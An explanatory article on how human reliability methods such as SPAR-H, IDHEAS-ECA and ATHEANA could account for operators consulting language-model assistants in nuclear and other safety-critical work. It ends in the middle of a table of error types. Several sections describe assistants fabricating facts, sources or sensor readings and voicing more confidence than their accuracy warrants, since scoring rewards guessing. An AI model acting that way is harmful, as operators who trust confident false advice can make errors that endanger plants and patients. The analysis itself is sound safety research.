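# Human reliability when operators consult language-model assistants in safety-critical work

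## How human error is quantified and how free-text advice differs from alarms

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for identifying the errors people could make in a safety-critical task and estimating their probability. Much of it comes from nuclear power, where the estimates are used in a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the plant that combines equipment failures and human errors to estimate how often outcomes such as core damage would occur. Analysts in aviation, medicine and the process industries use related methods.

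These methods were developed for workplaces where an operator watches displays, hears alarms and follows written procedures that engineers checked beforehand. With a language-model assistant, the operator can also ask questions in ordinary language and get fluent answers. These answers are often useful but sometimes false, and nobody has reviewed them. A reactor operator, clinician, pilot or maintenance technician who consults the assistant has to decide whether to act on its answer.

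### From a failure event to a probability

The basic unit of human reliability analysis is the human failure event, an action or inaction, defined in the risk model, that defeats a safety function. An example is "The crew fails to start auxiliary feedwater in time." Many different mistakes could cause this event, such as a misread gauge, a wrong diagnosis or a skipped step, but they all leave the plant without feedwater. The human error probability (HEP) is the probability that the event occurs when the situation demands the task. An HEP of 0.01 means one expected failure per hundred demands. Conditions that raise or lower the HEP, such as available time or training, are called performance shaping factors.

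The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses SPAR-H, a worksheet method for calculating human error probabilities (HEPs), in its plant risk models. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) divides a failure event into diagnosis and action. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from interpreting confusing readings to deciding to act, and starts from a nominal HEP of 0.01. Action covers the execution and starts from 0.001, a figure based on error rates for tasks like pressing a button or turning a dial. The analyst then rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics and the human-machine interface, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, which is 1 if the factor makes no particular difference.

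Suppose the feedwater crew works under high stress (multiplier 2) on a moderately complex problem (also 2), with everything else nominal. The diagnosis HEP is 0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04. If only stress affects the execution, the action HEP is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. The event occurs if either part fails, so the analyst adds the two and gets 0.042. (Strictly one should subtract their product, 0.00008, which hardly matters when both numbers are small.)

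Now suppose the level instruments are also misleading, with a multiplier of 50. The diagnosis HEP becomes 0.01 × 200 = 2, which is no probability at all. For such cases SPAR-H has a correction. With N for the nominal HEP and C for the product of the multipliers:

HEP = (N × C) / (N × (C − 1) + 1)

Here the formula gives 2 / (0.01 × 199 + 1) = 2 / 2.99, or about 0.67. It multiplies the odds of failure, rather than the probability, by C, so the result can approach 1 but never exceed it.

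If an assistant gave bad advice, an analyst would probably first choose SPAR-H's "missing/misleading" rating, which has the multiplier of 50. This rating covers instruments that read wrongly and instruments with such a poor history that operators ignore them even when they are right. The HEP is therefore the same whether the operator believes a false indication or disbelieves a true one. That may be good enough for a gauge, but for an assistant the two failures call for opposite remedies.

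SPAR-H also accounts for dependence, where one failure changes the probability of the next. Whaley and colleagues attribute dependence to mindset, in which the crew forms a wrong picture of the situation and the picture persists. Information from any source can break the dependence if it makes the crew correct its diagnosis, while misleading feedback reinforces it, so an assistant's advice could plausibly do either.

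### Where in the thinking, and in what circumstances

The multipliers give no indication of which part of the thinking went wrong. A newer method has a finer division. NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, breaks a failure event into critical tasks, each of which must succeed, and describes every task through up to five cognitive functions:

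- Detection: noticing cues or gathering information.
- Understanding: fitting the pieces together with one's mental model to make sense of the situation.
- Decision-making: choosing strategies, planning, weighing options.
- Action execution: carrying out the decision on some physical component or system.
- Interteam coordination: the way separate teams work together on the task.

A task fails if any function it needs fails. Analysts describe the circumstances with 20 performance-influencing factors, the method's name for shaping factors, and take the underlying error rates from a database of human errors. The probabilities of these failures are summed to give Pc. Pt is the probability that the crew does everything correctly but too late, given uncertainty in both the time available and the time required. The overall HEP is 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt). With a Pc of 0.02 and a Pt of 0.01, it is about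 0.03.

The division is useful for analyzing assistants because one answer can affect several functions. A sentence reporting that the level is falling can affect detection, one giving a stuck valve as the cause can affect understanding, and a recommendation to isolate the line can affect decision-making. NRC defines interteam coordination as interactions between teams of personnel only, so it does not cover an exchange between operator and assistant.

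Both methods start from a failure event already in the risk model. ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis) starts from accidents, and from the observation that trained crews with good procedures rarely cause disasters by random slips. NRC's *ATHEANA User's Guide* (2007) describes how, in the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, auxiliary feedwater was unavailable for a time and a relief valve had stuck partly open. The resulting indications led the crew to believe that the reactor coolant system was full, so they stopped safety injection, the flow of emergency water that the core needed, and kept it off while signs of trouble accumulated.

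ATHEANA calls such circumstances an error-forcing context, meaning a combination of plant conditions and shaping factors that makes an unsafe action much more likely. The web notes *ATHEANA* describe it as a context in which the unsafe action looks reasonable or even correct. Analysts begin with the expected course of an accident, then search for plausible deviations from it that could mislead a crew. To estimate the human error probability (HEP), experts who know the plant and its operators discuss the evidence, each give an estimate with a range, and work towards a consensus value.

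Stopping safety injection was an error of commission, an overt act that made things worse. An error of omission is a failure to do something needed. Risk models have traditionally concentrated on omissions, such as missed procedure steps, which fits the accident record badly. In the technical basis for ATHEANA (2000), NRC cites a 1995 review that found 14 events in 41 months in which someone inappropriately bypassed an engineered safety feature. The focus on omissions matters here because wrong advice from an assistant is an obvious way to cause an error of commission.

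In 1999 an advisory committee to the NRC pointed out that ATHEANA defined an error-forcing context as one in which error is likely, but elsewhere allowed contexts so weak that error was no more likely than usual. The objection is fair, and it means ATHEANA is better at finding dangerous situations than at quantifying them. The web notes *Human Reliability Analysis* point out that none of the three methods, in its standard form, accounts for advice from an AI system. Researchers have begun to propose new shaping factors and event trees to fill this gap.

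### An alarm and an answer

Alarms, which human reliability analysis (HRA) handles well, help show why the gap is hard to fill. An alarm monitors one condition, which is either present or absent, and the alarm either sounds or does not, so there are four possible combinations. Two rates describe its performance. The hit rate is the share of cases with the condition in which the alarm sounds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of cases without the condition in which it sounds.

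From an alarm's hit rate, its false-alarm rate and the frequency of the fault, an engineer can work out how likely the fault is when the alarm sounds and when it stays silent. For example, a hypothetical alarm might have a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, for a fault present on one occasion in a thousand. Out of 100,000 occasions, it sounds for 95 of the 100 faults and for 1,998 of the 99,900 normal ones. Only about one alarm in 22 is genuine, so operators will probably learn to distrust it. Silence is far more reliable, because a fault is present on only 5 of the nearly 98,000 quiet occasions, or about one in 20,000.

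To do this calculation for a free-text answer, an analyst must first make several choices about what to count. The table compares alarms and free-text advice on the points where those choices arise.

| Point of comparison | Alarm | Free-text answer |
|---|---|---|
| Range of outputs | On or off, or a short list of levels | Practically unlimited |
| Partial correctness | Right or wrong for the given state | Right cause, wrong valve number |
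| Expressed confidence | At most a fixed priority | In the phrasing, and a poor guide to accuracy |
| Dependence on wording | None, since a sensor supplies the input | New phrasing can bring a new answer |
| Repeatability | Same reading, same result, unless the device is faulty | Can vary for an identical question |
| Cost of checking | Usually a look at related instruments | A separate check for each claim |
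| Meaning of silence | Probably no fault, with a miss rate that engineers can measure | Unclear |

Partly correct advice is the hardest to quantify. Suppose an assistant correctly attributes a falling water level to a leaking valve and gives the right procedure, but names the wrong valve to close. Whether that counts as a hit depends on what the operator does next. A technician who knows the system would close the right valve, but a newcomer would isolate a healthy line. The analyst therefore has to know something about the operator to score the answer, which is never necessary for an alarm.

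The assistant's input also depends on how the operator words the question. "Why is the level falling?" and "Is the level falling because of the feed pump?" can describe the same plant state, but the second question already contains a diagnosis. An assistant's measured accuracy is therefore specific to the questions tested as well as the plant states, and a stressed operator on a night shift may ask different questions from those in the acceptance test.

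The web notes *Automation Bias* contrast an alarm, which either fires or does not, with a language model, which can produce an analysis that is detailed, confident and wrong. Detail usually makes advice more persuasive, but it also adds claims to verify, so the answers that most need checking may take the most effort to check.

If an assistant doesn't mention a second leak, the operator can't tell from the text alone whether the assistant had data that ruled one out, had no access to the relevant sensor, or answered only the narrow question it was asked.

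The comparison understates one weakness of alarms, which is that they cover only conditions their designers foresaw. A bad accident can also set off hundreds of them at once. An operator can ask an assistant about a combination of failures that no designer considered, and ATHEANA's accident histories show trained crews making errors in just such situations. This open-endedness is much of the reason for wanting an assistant, though it is also why the two-number description used for alarms does not work for assistants.

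### How a language model composes an answer

Several entries in the table follow from how language models produce text. Given the question and the text written so far, a model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text and repeats the process. These random draws are one reason identical questions can receive different answers. No step in this basic loop checks whether the text is true.

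Fabrication, which many papers call hallucination, is content that an assistant presents as fact but that has no basis in its sources or in reality. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. One question to one 2025 model does not establish an error rate, but their theory would predict this pattern.

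Kalai and colleagues relate the errors a language model generates to the mistakes it makes when sorting valid statements from plausible false ones. Any language model can do this sorting, if imperfectly, by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that rarely generated false statements would therefore sort well, so where sorting is impossible, the model must generate errors. They prove that the rate of generated errors is at least about twice the rate of sorting mistakes, less some correction terms that are small in the cases of interest.

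Birthdays are a bad case for sorting because no pattern connects a person to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a model that has completed only its first stage of training will fabricate answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. Valve numbers and alarm setpoints at a particular plant look rather similar, because they are arbitrary and seldom appear in public text.

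Later training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a guess with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 on average, while abstaining scores 0. Most safety-critical work is much closer to this scheme than to the usual tests, because a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer.

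*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes part of the problem to training on human ratings, since raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. It also reports that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. But *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work in which larger models judged their own accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. So a model may have a usable signal of doubt that its wording doesn't convey to the operator. The same paper cites a proof that no language model can avoid fabrication on every possible input. This is less worrying than it sounds for a plant with a bounded set of topics, because the proof doesn't establish how often a model will fabricate answers to the questions its operators will ask.

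Retrieval is the usual engineering response to fabrication. The software searches documents such as the plant's procedures or a hospital's guidelines and adds the relevant passages to the model's input along with the question. A detail such as a valve number no longer has to come from training, and the answer can cite a page for the operator to open. Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces fabrication but argue that it does not eliminate it. Training with right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing conclusive, and a model can miscalculate even with the right document in its input. A citation also helps an operator check the answer only if the operator opens the cited page.

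### Automation bias and how to measure reliance

Research on whether operators follow automated advice long predates language models. Automation bias means using such advice in place of one's own search for evidence. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) divides the consequences of this bias into the two kinds of error that ATHEANA distinguishes. In a commission error, the operator follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence. In an omission error, the operator takes the lack of a prompt as evidence that nothing is wrong and fails to act, though the system may have been unable to detect the problem.

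The evidence for automation bias is old and fairly strong. Stein cites a systematic review that found it across fields, even among users who knew the system was imperfect. He also describes simulator studies in which pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, after saying beforehand that they would not. Expertise reduces the bias but does not remove it. A colleague may not help much either. In one experiment, teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag. This matters when an analyst credits a second checker in an HRA, particularly if both people have read the same answer from the same assistant.

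All of this work concerns automation in general, and the effects may differ in size for free text. *Automation Bias* also describes the opposite failure, in which operators receive so much generic or unhelpful text that they stop reading it and miss the answer that matters. The effect is the same as with the ignored gauge in SPAR-H.

A useful measure has to detect both over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 paper on such measures, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In the standard experiment, each person answers a case alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. The table below shows 100 invented cases. In the last row, the person and the assistant make the same mistake.

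| First answer | Advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 (switched) | 5 (kept) |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 (kept) | 4 (switched) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The correct-advice adoption rate uses the second row, where the person was first wrong and the advice was right. The person switched in 15 of those 20 cases, so the rate is 75%. The wrong-advice resistance rate uses the third row, where the person was first right and the advice was wrong. The person kept the right answer in 6 of those 10 cases, so the rate is 60%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls these rates relative AI-reliance and relative self-reliance.

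Simpler measures do not separate good changes from bad ones. Accuracy in the table rises from 75% before advice to 86% after it, but these figures do not show that the advice also caused four errors. Another common measure, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the switch fraction, is how often people change their answer to match the advice. Here they did so in 19 of 30 disagreements, a count that combines 15 good changes with 4 bad ones.

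Accuracy depends on the quality of the assistant's advice as well as on the two rates. A worse assistant might be wrong in 40 of the 75 cases the same people first had right, and right in only 12 of the 25 they first had wrong. With the rates unchanged at 75% and 60%, they would finish with 35 + 24 + 9 = 68 right answers, fewer than the 75 they would have had alone.

The table is also harder to apply to real work than to the experiment. It requires advice that is clearly right or wrong, but free-text advice is often partly right and partly wrong. It also requires the operator to have an initial answer. Many people may consult the assistant before forming a view, and both rates are then undefined because there is no initial answer to switch from.

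To calculate an HEP from the table, an analyst would also need to know how often, in actual use, the advice is wrong when the operator would have been right. In the table this happens in 10 of 100 cases, and the operator gives way in 4 of those 10, which produces the four harmful switches. Experiments can measure how often operators give way, but the rate of wrong advice is usually chosen by the experimenters, who decide in advance which pieces of advice will be wrong.

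## Proposals for adding language-model advice to reliability methods

*Nuclear AI Wiki* (Hildebrandt, 2026) describes how an analyst might include an assistant in a human reliability analysis. The wiki is a set of working notes by Michael Hildebrandt, a researcher at the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) in Norway, based on six of his reports. The notes, which include pages titled *Human Reliability Analysis* and *ATHEANA*, propose new failure events, new shaping factors and an event tree, but contain no measurements. Hildebrandt labels all the probabilities illustrative because he knew of no data on error rates in nuclear work with an assistant.

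The notes also need correcting in places. They give IDHEAS-ECA the report number NUREG-2199, which belongs to an earlier method called IDHEAS that NRC published in March 2017. NRC's report on IDHEAS-ECA, from October 2022, is NUREG-2256. Hildebrandt (2026) gives the right number in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, a paper for the PSAM 18 conference on probabilistic safety assessment in July 2026. He also proposes that every page in a wiki for reliability analysts should carry a status, such as draft, reviewed or superseded. His own pages on the methods have no status and would probably count as drafts.

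### Three failure events

The *Human Reliability Analysis* page lists three new human failure events: an operator follows wrong advice, overrides correct advice, or accepts a fabrication as fact.

In a risk model, however, a human failure event has to defeat a safety function, and none of these necessarily does. An operator who follows wrong advice to close a valve may leave the plant without feedwater, or may make no difference. The event in the model would still be "The crew fails to start auxiliary feedwater in time", and following wrong advice would be another way for it to happen, so the list is more useful as a list of ways that failure events can happen.

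Its entries also overlap. Suppose an assistant fabricates a pressure limit and recommends stopping a pump to stay below it. An operator who believes the limit and stops the pump both misses a fabrication and follows wrong advice, so an analyst who adds the two probabilities counts one error twice. An operator who believes the limit but leaves the pump running has done no harm. A separate entry for fabrications makes sense mainly when the answer contains no recommendation. For example, the assistant might report a normal reading from a sensor it cannot access, and the operator might then stop looking for a leak.

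The list does not include omission errors. If an assistant's answer about one leak leaves out a second, an operator who follows its good advice can miss the second leak without overriding anything or believing anything false.

### Four shaping factors

Nuclear AI Wiki's *Performance Shaping Factors* proposes four shaping factors for work with an assistant. To be useful, a new factor should not repeat one already in the method, and an analyst should be able to rate it before the event.

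| Proposed factor | Can an analyst observe it beforehand? | Main overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Advice reliability | As a test score for a type of question, but not for the answer the operator will get | Reliability of information (IDHEAS-ECA), ergonomics (SPAR-H) |
| Trust calibration | Only by watching operators respond to right and wrong advice | Experience and training |
| Communication quality | Yes, from sample answers | Ergonomics, procedures |
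| Specificity of the recommendation | Yes, from sample answers | Communication quality |

The existing factors are broad, which explains much of the overlap. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that SPAR-H's ergonomics factor already includes the adequacy of computer software. They suggest that an analyst could also cover an AI system under complexity or training. But nobody had such a system in mind when setting these factors' values.

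Advice reliability is the probability that the advice is correct for a given type of task. Engineers can estimate a pump's reliability from years of records on similar pumps, but the Nuclear AI Wiki notes that operating experience cannot provide a failure rate for an assistant in the same way. An analyst could instead ask the assistant a few hundred questions about the plant and count the errors.

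Trust calibration is how well an operator's trust matches the assistant's actual reliability, so it can change even when the operator doesn't. If a software update makes the assistant less reliable, an operator whose trust was well calibrated would then trust it too much. A single multiplier also can't represent the effect of trust, because more trust makes errors more likely when the advice is wrong and less likely when it is right. The correct-advice adoption rate and the wrong-advice resistance rate would work better because they separate these two effects and an analyst can measure both in a simulator.

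The effect of specificity also depends on whether the advice is correct. "Close valve 14B" is more helpful than "check the isolation valves" if 14B is the right valve, and more dangerous if it isn't. The wiki also defines communication quality as the clarity and specificity of the assistant's output, so specificity appears in two of the four factors.

### Whether correctness is a factor or an event

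Nuclear AI Wiki's *Report 5*, a summary of the report behind these pages, has a slightly different list, with the correctness of the recommendation instead of specificity. It also makes correctness a branch in an event tree. An analyst who used correctness both as a list item and as a branch would count each wrong answer twice. Adding advice reliability would count it a third time, because advice reliability is the probability that the advice is correct.

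The correctness of the model's answer belongs on a branch of the event tree rather than among the performance shaping factors. A shaping factor describes conditions that an analyst can rate in advance, such as poor lighting or a short time window. Whether an answer is correct depends on what the operator asks and what the model happens to generate, so the analyst can only assign it a probability beforehand.

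Instruments can fail by chance, and SPAR-H's rating for misleading instruments gives the HEP on the assumption that the instrument is misleading. How often this happens is a separate question. The same division works for an assistant. The rate of wrong answers determines how often each branch occurs, and the shaping factors describe how operators behave on each branch. Specificity can then lower the HEP when the advice is right and raise it when the advice is wrong.

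### The event tree, with invented values

Nuclear AI Wiki's *PSA Integration* sets out a tree with four branches, because the advice can be right or wrong and the operator can follow or override it. (PSA stands for probabilistic safety assessment, another name for probabilistic risk assessment.)

The following example uses invented values. The advice is wrong 5% of the time, and the operator follows it in 35% of those cases. When the advice is right, the operator errs 0.5% of the time, either by overriding it or by making a slip while carrying it out.

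| Advice | Operator | Calculation | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Follows it | 0.05 × 0.35 | 0.0175 | Failure |
| Wrong | Overrides it | 0.05 × 0.65 | 0.0325 | Success |
| Right | Overrides it or slips | 0.95 × 0.005 | 0.00475 | Failure |
| Right | Follows it correctly | 0.95 × 0.995 | 0.94525 | Success |

Adding the two failure branches, 0.0175 and 0.00475, gives a human error probability (HEP) of about 0.022. If operators working alone have an HEP of 0.01, the assistant more than doubles it. If the task is harder and the unaided HEP is 0.05, the same assistant cuts it by more than half.

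With w for the rate of wrong advice, f for the rate at which operators follow it, and e for the error rate when the advice is right:

HEP = wf + (1 − w)e

Under this formula, an assistant is most likely to raise the HEP on tasks that operators already do well. With f and e as above, it improves on an unaided HEP of 0.01 only if fewer than about 1.4% of its answers are wrong. For an unaided HEP of 0.05, the threshold is about 13%.

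The Nuclear AI Wiki reports that most of the uncertainty in preliminary analyses comes from the reliability of the advice and the operator's tendency to follow it without checking. In the example, the probability that the advice is wrong (w) multiplied by the probability that the operator follows it without checking (f) accounts for nearly four fifths of the human error probability (HEP). Halving either w or f lowers the HEP by about 0.009.

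In practice, it may be hard to reduce a model's wrong answers without making operators more likely to follow those that remain. Stein describes "learned carelessness", in which users of a reliable system stop checking because errors are rare. He warns that an aid with 95% accuracy may cause its worst failures after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. He is writing about reviewers of safety documents, but the mechanism could well apply to operators. Suppose a better model reduces wrong answers from 5% to 2%, and operators respond by following 80% of the wrong answers instead of 35%. The HEP is then 0.016 + 0.0049, or about 0.021, and nearly all the benefit is lost.

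The tree also underestimates the HEP because it counts every override of wrong advice as a success. An operator who rejects a bad recommendation still has to find the right action, perhaps with less time. If 20% of these operators then make their own error, the HEP rises by 0.0325 × 0.2 = 0.0065, to about 0.029.

Overall averages can obscure the situations most important for risk modeling. Suppose, again with invented values, that 90% of questions are routine. The assistant is wrong on 2% of these, and operators follow 10% of the wrong answers. The other 10% of questions concern unusual accidents, where the assistant is wrong 32% of the time and operators follow 49% of the wrong answers. The overall rates are still 5% and 35%, and the overall HEP is 0.022, but the HEP is about 0.007 for the routine questions and 0.16 for the accident questions. An analyst modeling an accident needs the second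 figure, which a general accuracy test would not provide.

Since there are no data, Hildebrandt recommends a screening calculation that uses pessimistic values to check whether the assistant still brings a net benefit. The result depends heavily on how pessimistic the analyst is. If 20% of the assistant's answers are wrong and operators follow 80% of those, the HEP is 0.164, and the assistant would fail the screening for almost any task that a plant already trusts its crews to do. An analyst could learn little about the actual assistant from such a failure.

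### How each method would supply the numbers

The tree needs an error probability for each branch, and the three established methods would produce it in different ways.

Nuclear AI Wiki's *SPAR-H* proposes adding advice reliability and trust calibration to the method's eight multipliers. This would be easy, because Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, describe multipliers that typically represent nominal, degraded and severely degraded performance, with some for enhanced performance, so a good assistant could have a multiplier below 1. But one multiplier per assistant isn't enough, because the assistant's effect varies with the operator's unaided human error probability. In the worked example, the same assistant multiplies an unaided probability of 0.01 by 2.2 and one of 0.05 by 0.45.

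Hildebrandt sees a more fundamental limitation in how SPAR-H treats dependence. The method has five levels for the effect of one human action on the next. With an assistant, the probability of an error depends on whether the previous action was correct, whether the advice was correct, and how the operator responded to it. But an event tree avoids much of this problem, because the analyst can fill in a separate SPAR-H worksheet for each combination of previous action and advice, and weight the results by how often each combination occurs.

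A single diagnosis needs two worksheets, one for wrong advice and one for right advice. If the analyst treats wrong advice as a misleading instrument, with a multiplier of 50, the HEP on that branch is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. With right advice and nominal conditions, it is 0.01. If 5% of answers are wrong, the total HEP is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.035. The procedure is sound enough, but the multiplier of 50 is for instruments, and there is no particular reason to expect operators to believe wrong advice as often as they believe a faulty gauge.

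Another objection in the wiki is that the dependence between operator and assistant is neither zero nor complete. This objection is weak, since three of SPAR-H's five dependence levels lie between those two. A stronger objection is that every level above zero makes a second failure more likely after a first, whereas good advice after a mistake should make a second failure less likely.

Nuclear AI Wiki's *IDHEAS-ECA* proposes four new failure modes within the method's cognitive functions. It assigns automation bias to decision-making, alert fatigue to detection, mode confusion to understanding, and reconciliation failure to teamwork. In alert fatigue, operators learn to ignore the assistant after too many worthless messages. Mode confusion is a misunderstanding of what the assistant knows or is currently doing. In reconciliation failure, an operator accepts or dismisses advice that conflicts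 with their own assessment without looking into the conflict. The wiki cites the teamwork function as the main reason IDHEAS-ECA is the most natural method to extend.

The fifth function in IDHEAS-ECA is interteam coordination, not teamwork, and it covers only exchanges between separate teams. The NRC puts interaction within a crew, such as sharing information and checking each other's work, under the other four functions. If the assistant counts as a member of the crew, reconciliation failure belongs under understanding or decision-making. The wiki's failure modes can be kept after this correction, but its main argument for preferring IDHEAS-ECA no longer holds.

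A better argument for IDHEAS-ECA is that its tables already contain conditions resembling bad advice. NRC gives a base HEP of 0.3, for both understanding and decision-making, when key information is misleading or inaccurate. The base HEP is 0.05 when the source could be unreliable and staff probably recognize this, and 0.026 when staff are biased towards a wrong strategy or have a mental model that doesn't match the situation. A further entry multiplies the HEP by 30 if the guidance contains no instruction to seek confirming data when the data may mislead staff.

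An analyst could therefore model wrong advice today without any new factor, but several entries fit, and they give different results. If the analyst treats the advice as creating a bias towards a wrong strategy, the human error probability on that branch is 0.026. Adding the entry for missing guidance raises it to 0.026 × 30 = 0.78. NRC completed the report in July 2022, before assistants of this kind were in general use, so the data behind it don't help analysts choose between these values.

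ATHEANA would treat wrong advice as part of an error-forcing context, because the advice can make an unsafe action look correct. The *ATHEANA* page suggests three questions for finding such contexts: which plant conditions could cause the assistant to give wrong advice, how the advice would fit with what the operator already expects, and what would lead the operator to follow it instead of recognizing the error. These questions usefully direct attention to commission errors, which the other two methods handle less well. The page understates the method's ability to produce numerical estimates, since NRC's user's guide includes a procedure for estimating human error probabilities.

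The search is the harder part because an assistant can be wrong even when the plant behaves as expected. Analysts would have to consider the questions operators might ask as well as plant conditions, with no obvious place to stop. The experts who supply the estimates would also have little experience of operators using assistants.

Nuclear AI Wiki's *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations* recommends using three methods in sequence: ATHEANA to find dangerous scenarios, IDHEAS-ECA to analyze how the failure occurs, and SPAR-H to calculate the HEP. Starting with ATHEANA makes sense, but the last step is harder to justify. IDHEAS-ECA already produces an HEP, and switching to SPAR-H would discard its detail about detection, understanding and decision-making.

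### The case for keeping the existing failure modes

Andreas Bye, who works at the same institute as Hildebrandt, doubts that AI calls for new failure modes. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, another paper for PSAM 18, Bye (2026) accepts that digital controls and automation may create failure modes that analysts have to consider. But when he asks whether automation or support systems built with AI would introduce any others, he answers "Maybe not". He thinks the human's role in relation to the technology matters, rather than how engineers implement it. Since most modern methods start from the human, he thinks analysts can keep using them.

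The NRC describes IDHEAS-ECA as "cognition centered, technology neutral", which gives him some support. The wiki's failure events also have fairly close precedents, such as the pilots who obeyed a false engine alert and operators who ignore a correct gauge. Fabrication is the hardest to match, because a faulty gauge doesn't come with a fluent explanation or a citation to a nonexistent procedure step. Still, fabrication gives the operator a wrong picture of the plant, and IDHEAS-ECA already includes failure of understanding.

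The five failure modes in IDHEAS-ECA are failures of its five functions, so almost any cognitive error will fit one of them, including errors that nobody has seen before. Fitting an error into one of these modes is therefore less impressive than it may seem, because an analyst can classify an error correctly without knowing how probable it is.

Bye expects the human role to shift from manual operation to monitoring and review, and asks whether people who have only ever monitored a plant will be able to intervene. Consulting an assistant adds another new task, writing the question. An analyst could count this as gathering information, which is part of detection, but none of the 20 factors in IDHEAS-ECA concerns how well an operator words a question.

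Bye is probably right that the wiki's new failure-mode categories are mostly familiar errors with a new cause. Hildebrandt has the stronger case on the event tree, because an analyst needs a separate branch for wrong advice in order to include its frequency. Skogstad and colleagues go further than Bye and would ideally create new task types and context factors for AI. They also point out that any version of the analysis will soon be out of date if the AI system keeps learning and changing.

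Bye thinks language models differ from earlier automation. He contrasts them with simpler machine-learning systems, which engineers can to some extent validate to give the same output for the same input. Developers may be satisfied with answers that are correct 94% of the time, he writes, whereas nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. To make up the difference, operators would have to catch all but about one in 60,000 of the wrong answers, but the lowest human error probability that the NRC assigns to understanding or decision-making is one in a thousand. Bye instead proposes confining the AI and basing the safety claim on conventional backup systems, so that the plant stays safe even if the operator follows wrong advice.

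## Audits of wrong answers and the human errors they can cause

An event tree for an assistant requires a rate of wrong advice, and audits of model output are the obvious source. Most of these audits come from medicine. The auditors compare a model's text with a reference or an expert's judgment, but don't observe whether anyone acts on it. Their results can therefore describe the wrong-advice branch, but not the probability that an operator follows the advice.

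### Why an accuracy figure is not enough

*PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten language models on 200 questions about power grids, without access to calculators or documents. The models answered 39% correctly on average, and the best, GPT-5.4, answered 73.5% correctly. GPT-5.4's scores ranged from 60% on numerical calculations to 87.5% on questions with possible false premises or missing information, and it scored 62.5% on questions about operating limits.

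Even the narrower figure combines different errors. An answer about operating limits counted as wrong if it either missed a violation or reported one that didn't exist. A grid controller who believes an answer that missed a violation leaves an overloaded line alone, which is an omission error. Believing a false report may lead the controller to cut off customers for no reason, which is a commission error. A risk model would treat these as separate human failure events, but the 62.5% doesn't show how many wrong answers were of each kind.

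The test also has to cover the right task. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) tested a 31-billion-parameter model on 14 past multiple-choice exams for reactor operators. Their best configuration answered 79.8% of the questions correctly, just below the pass mark of 80%, and passed eight of the 14 exams. But this part of the licensing exam has no questions on emergency operating procedures or a plant's technical specifications, where many of the events in a risk model arise.

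To connect a wrong answer with a human failure event, an analyst needs to know what kind of error it is, how plausible it looks, what other information could expose it, and what action it prompts. For example, a wrong valve number counts as one error in an accuracy score whether or not a valve with that number exists. If none exists, the operator loses only a minute at the panel, but if a neighboring valve has that number, the operator may isolate the wrong line.

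Plausibility is hard to judge, even for experts. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts reviewed a system's answers to questions about scholarly documents. One answer expanded "BVI" (blade-vortex interaction) as "boundary value problem" and built a consistent explanation on the mistake. Without prompting, only one to three of the experts mentioned any specific type of fabrication. They found many more when given an inventory of error types, which an operator in the middle of an event does not have.

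### Seven kinds of wrong answer

Published taxonomies sort errors for different purposes. *CuraView* (2026) classifies them by which information in the patient's record the text contradicts, with types such as wrong values, wrong times and reversed negations. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) has clusters for outdated references and for fabricated sources or guidelines. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (2025), which covers models that plan physical actions, distinguishes steps in the wrong order from missing steps.

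These categories describe the text of the wrong answers. The table merges them into seven and adds the human error that each could most easily cause. These pairings are a judgment, because the audits did not observe operators.

| Output error | Control-room example | Likely human error | Cue that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated fact or source | A normal reading from a sensor the assistant can't access | Omission if the answer reassures, commission if it calls for action | The instrument or the cited page |
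| Omission | No mention of a second leak, or of a check before a step | Omission, or commission if the operator proceeds without the check | The full written procedure |
| Right content, wrong context | A full-power limit applied during shutdown | Commission | The conditions the rule assumes |
| Wrong value or unit | A setpoint in bar that should be in psi | Commission | The original record or gauge |
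| Wrong step order | Starting a pump before opening its suction valve | Commission | An interlock or an unexpected reading |
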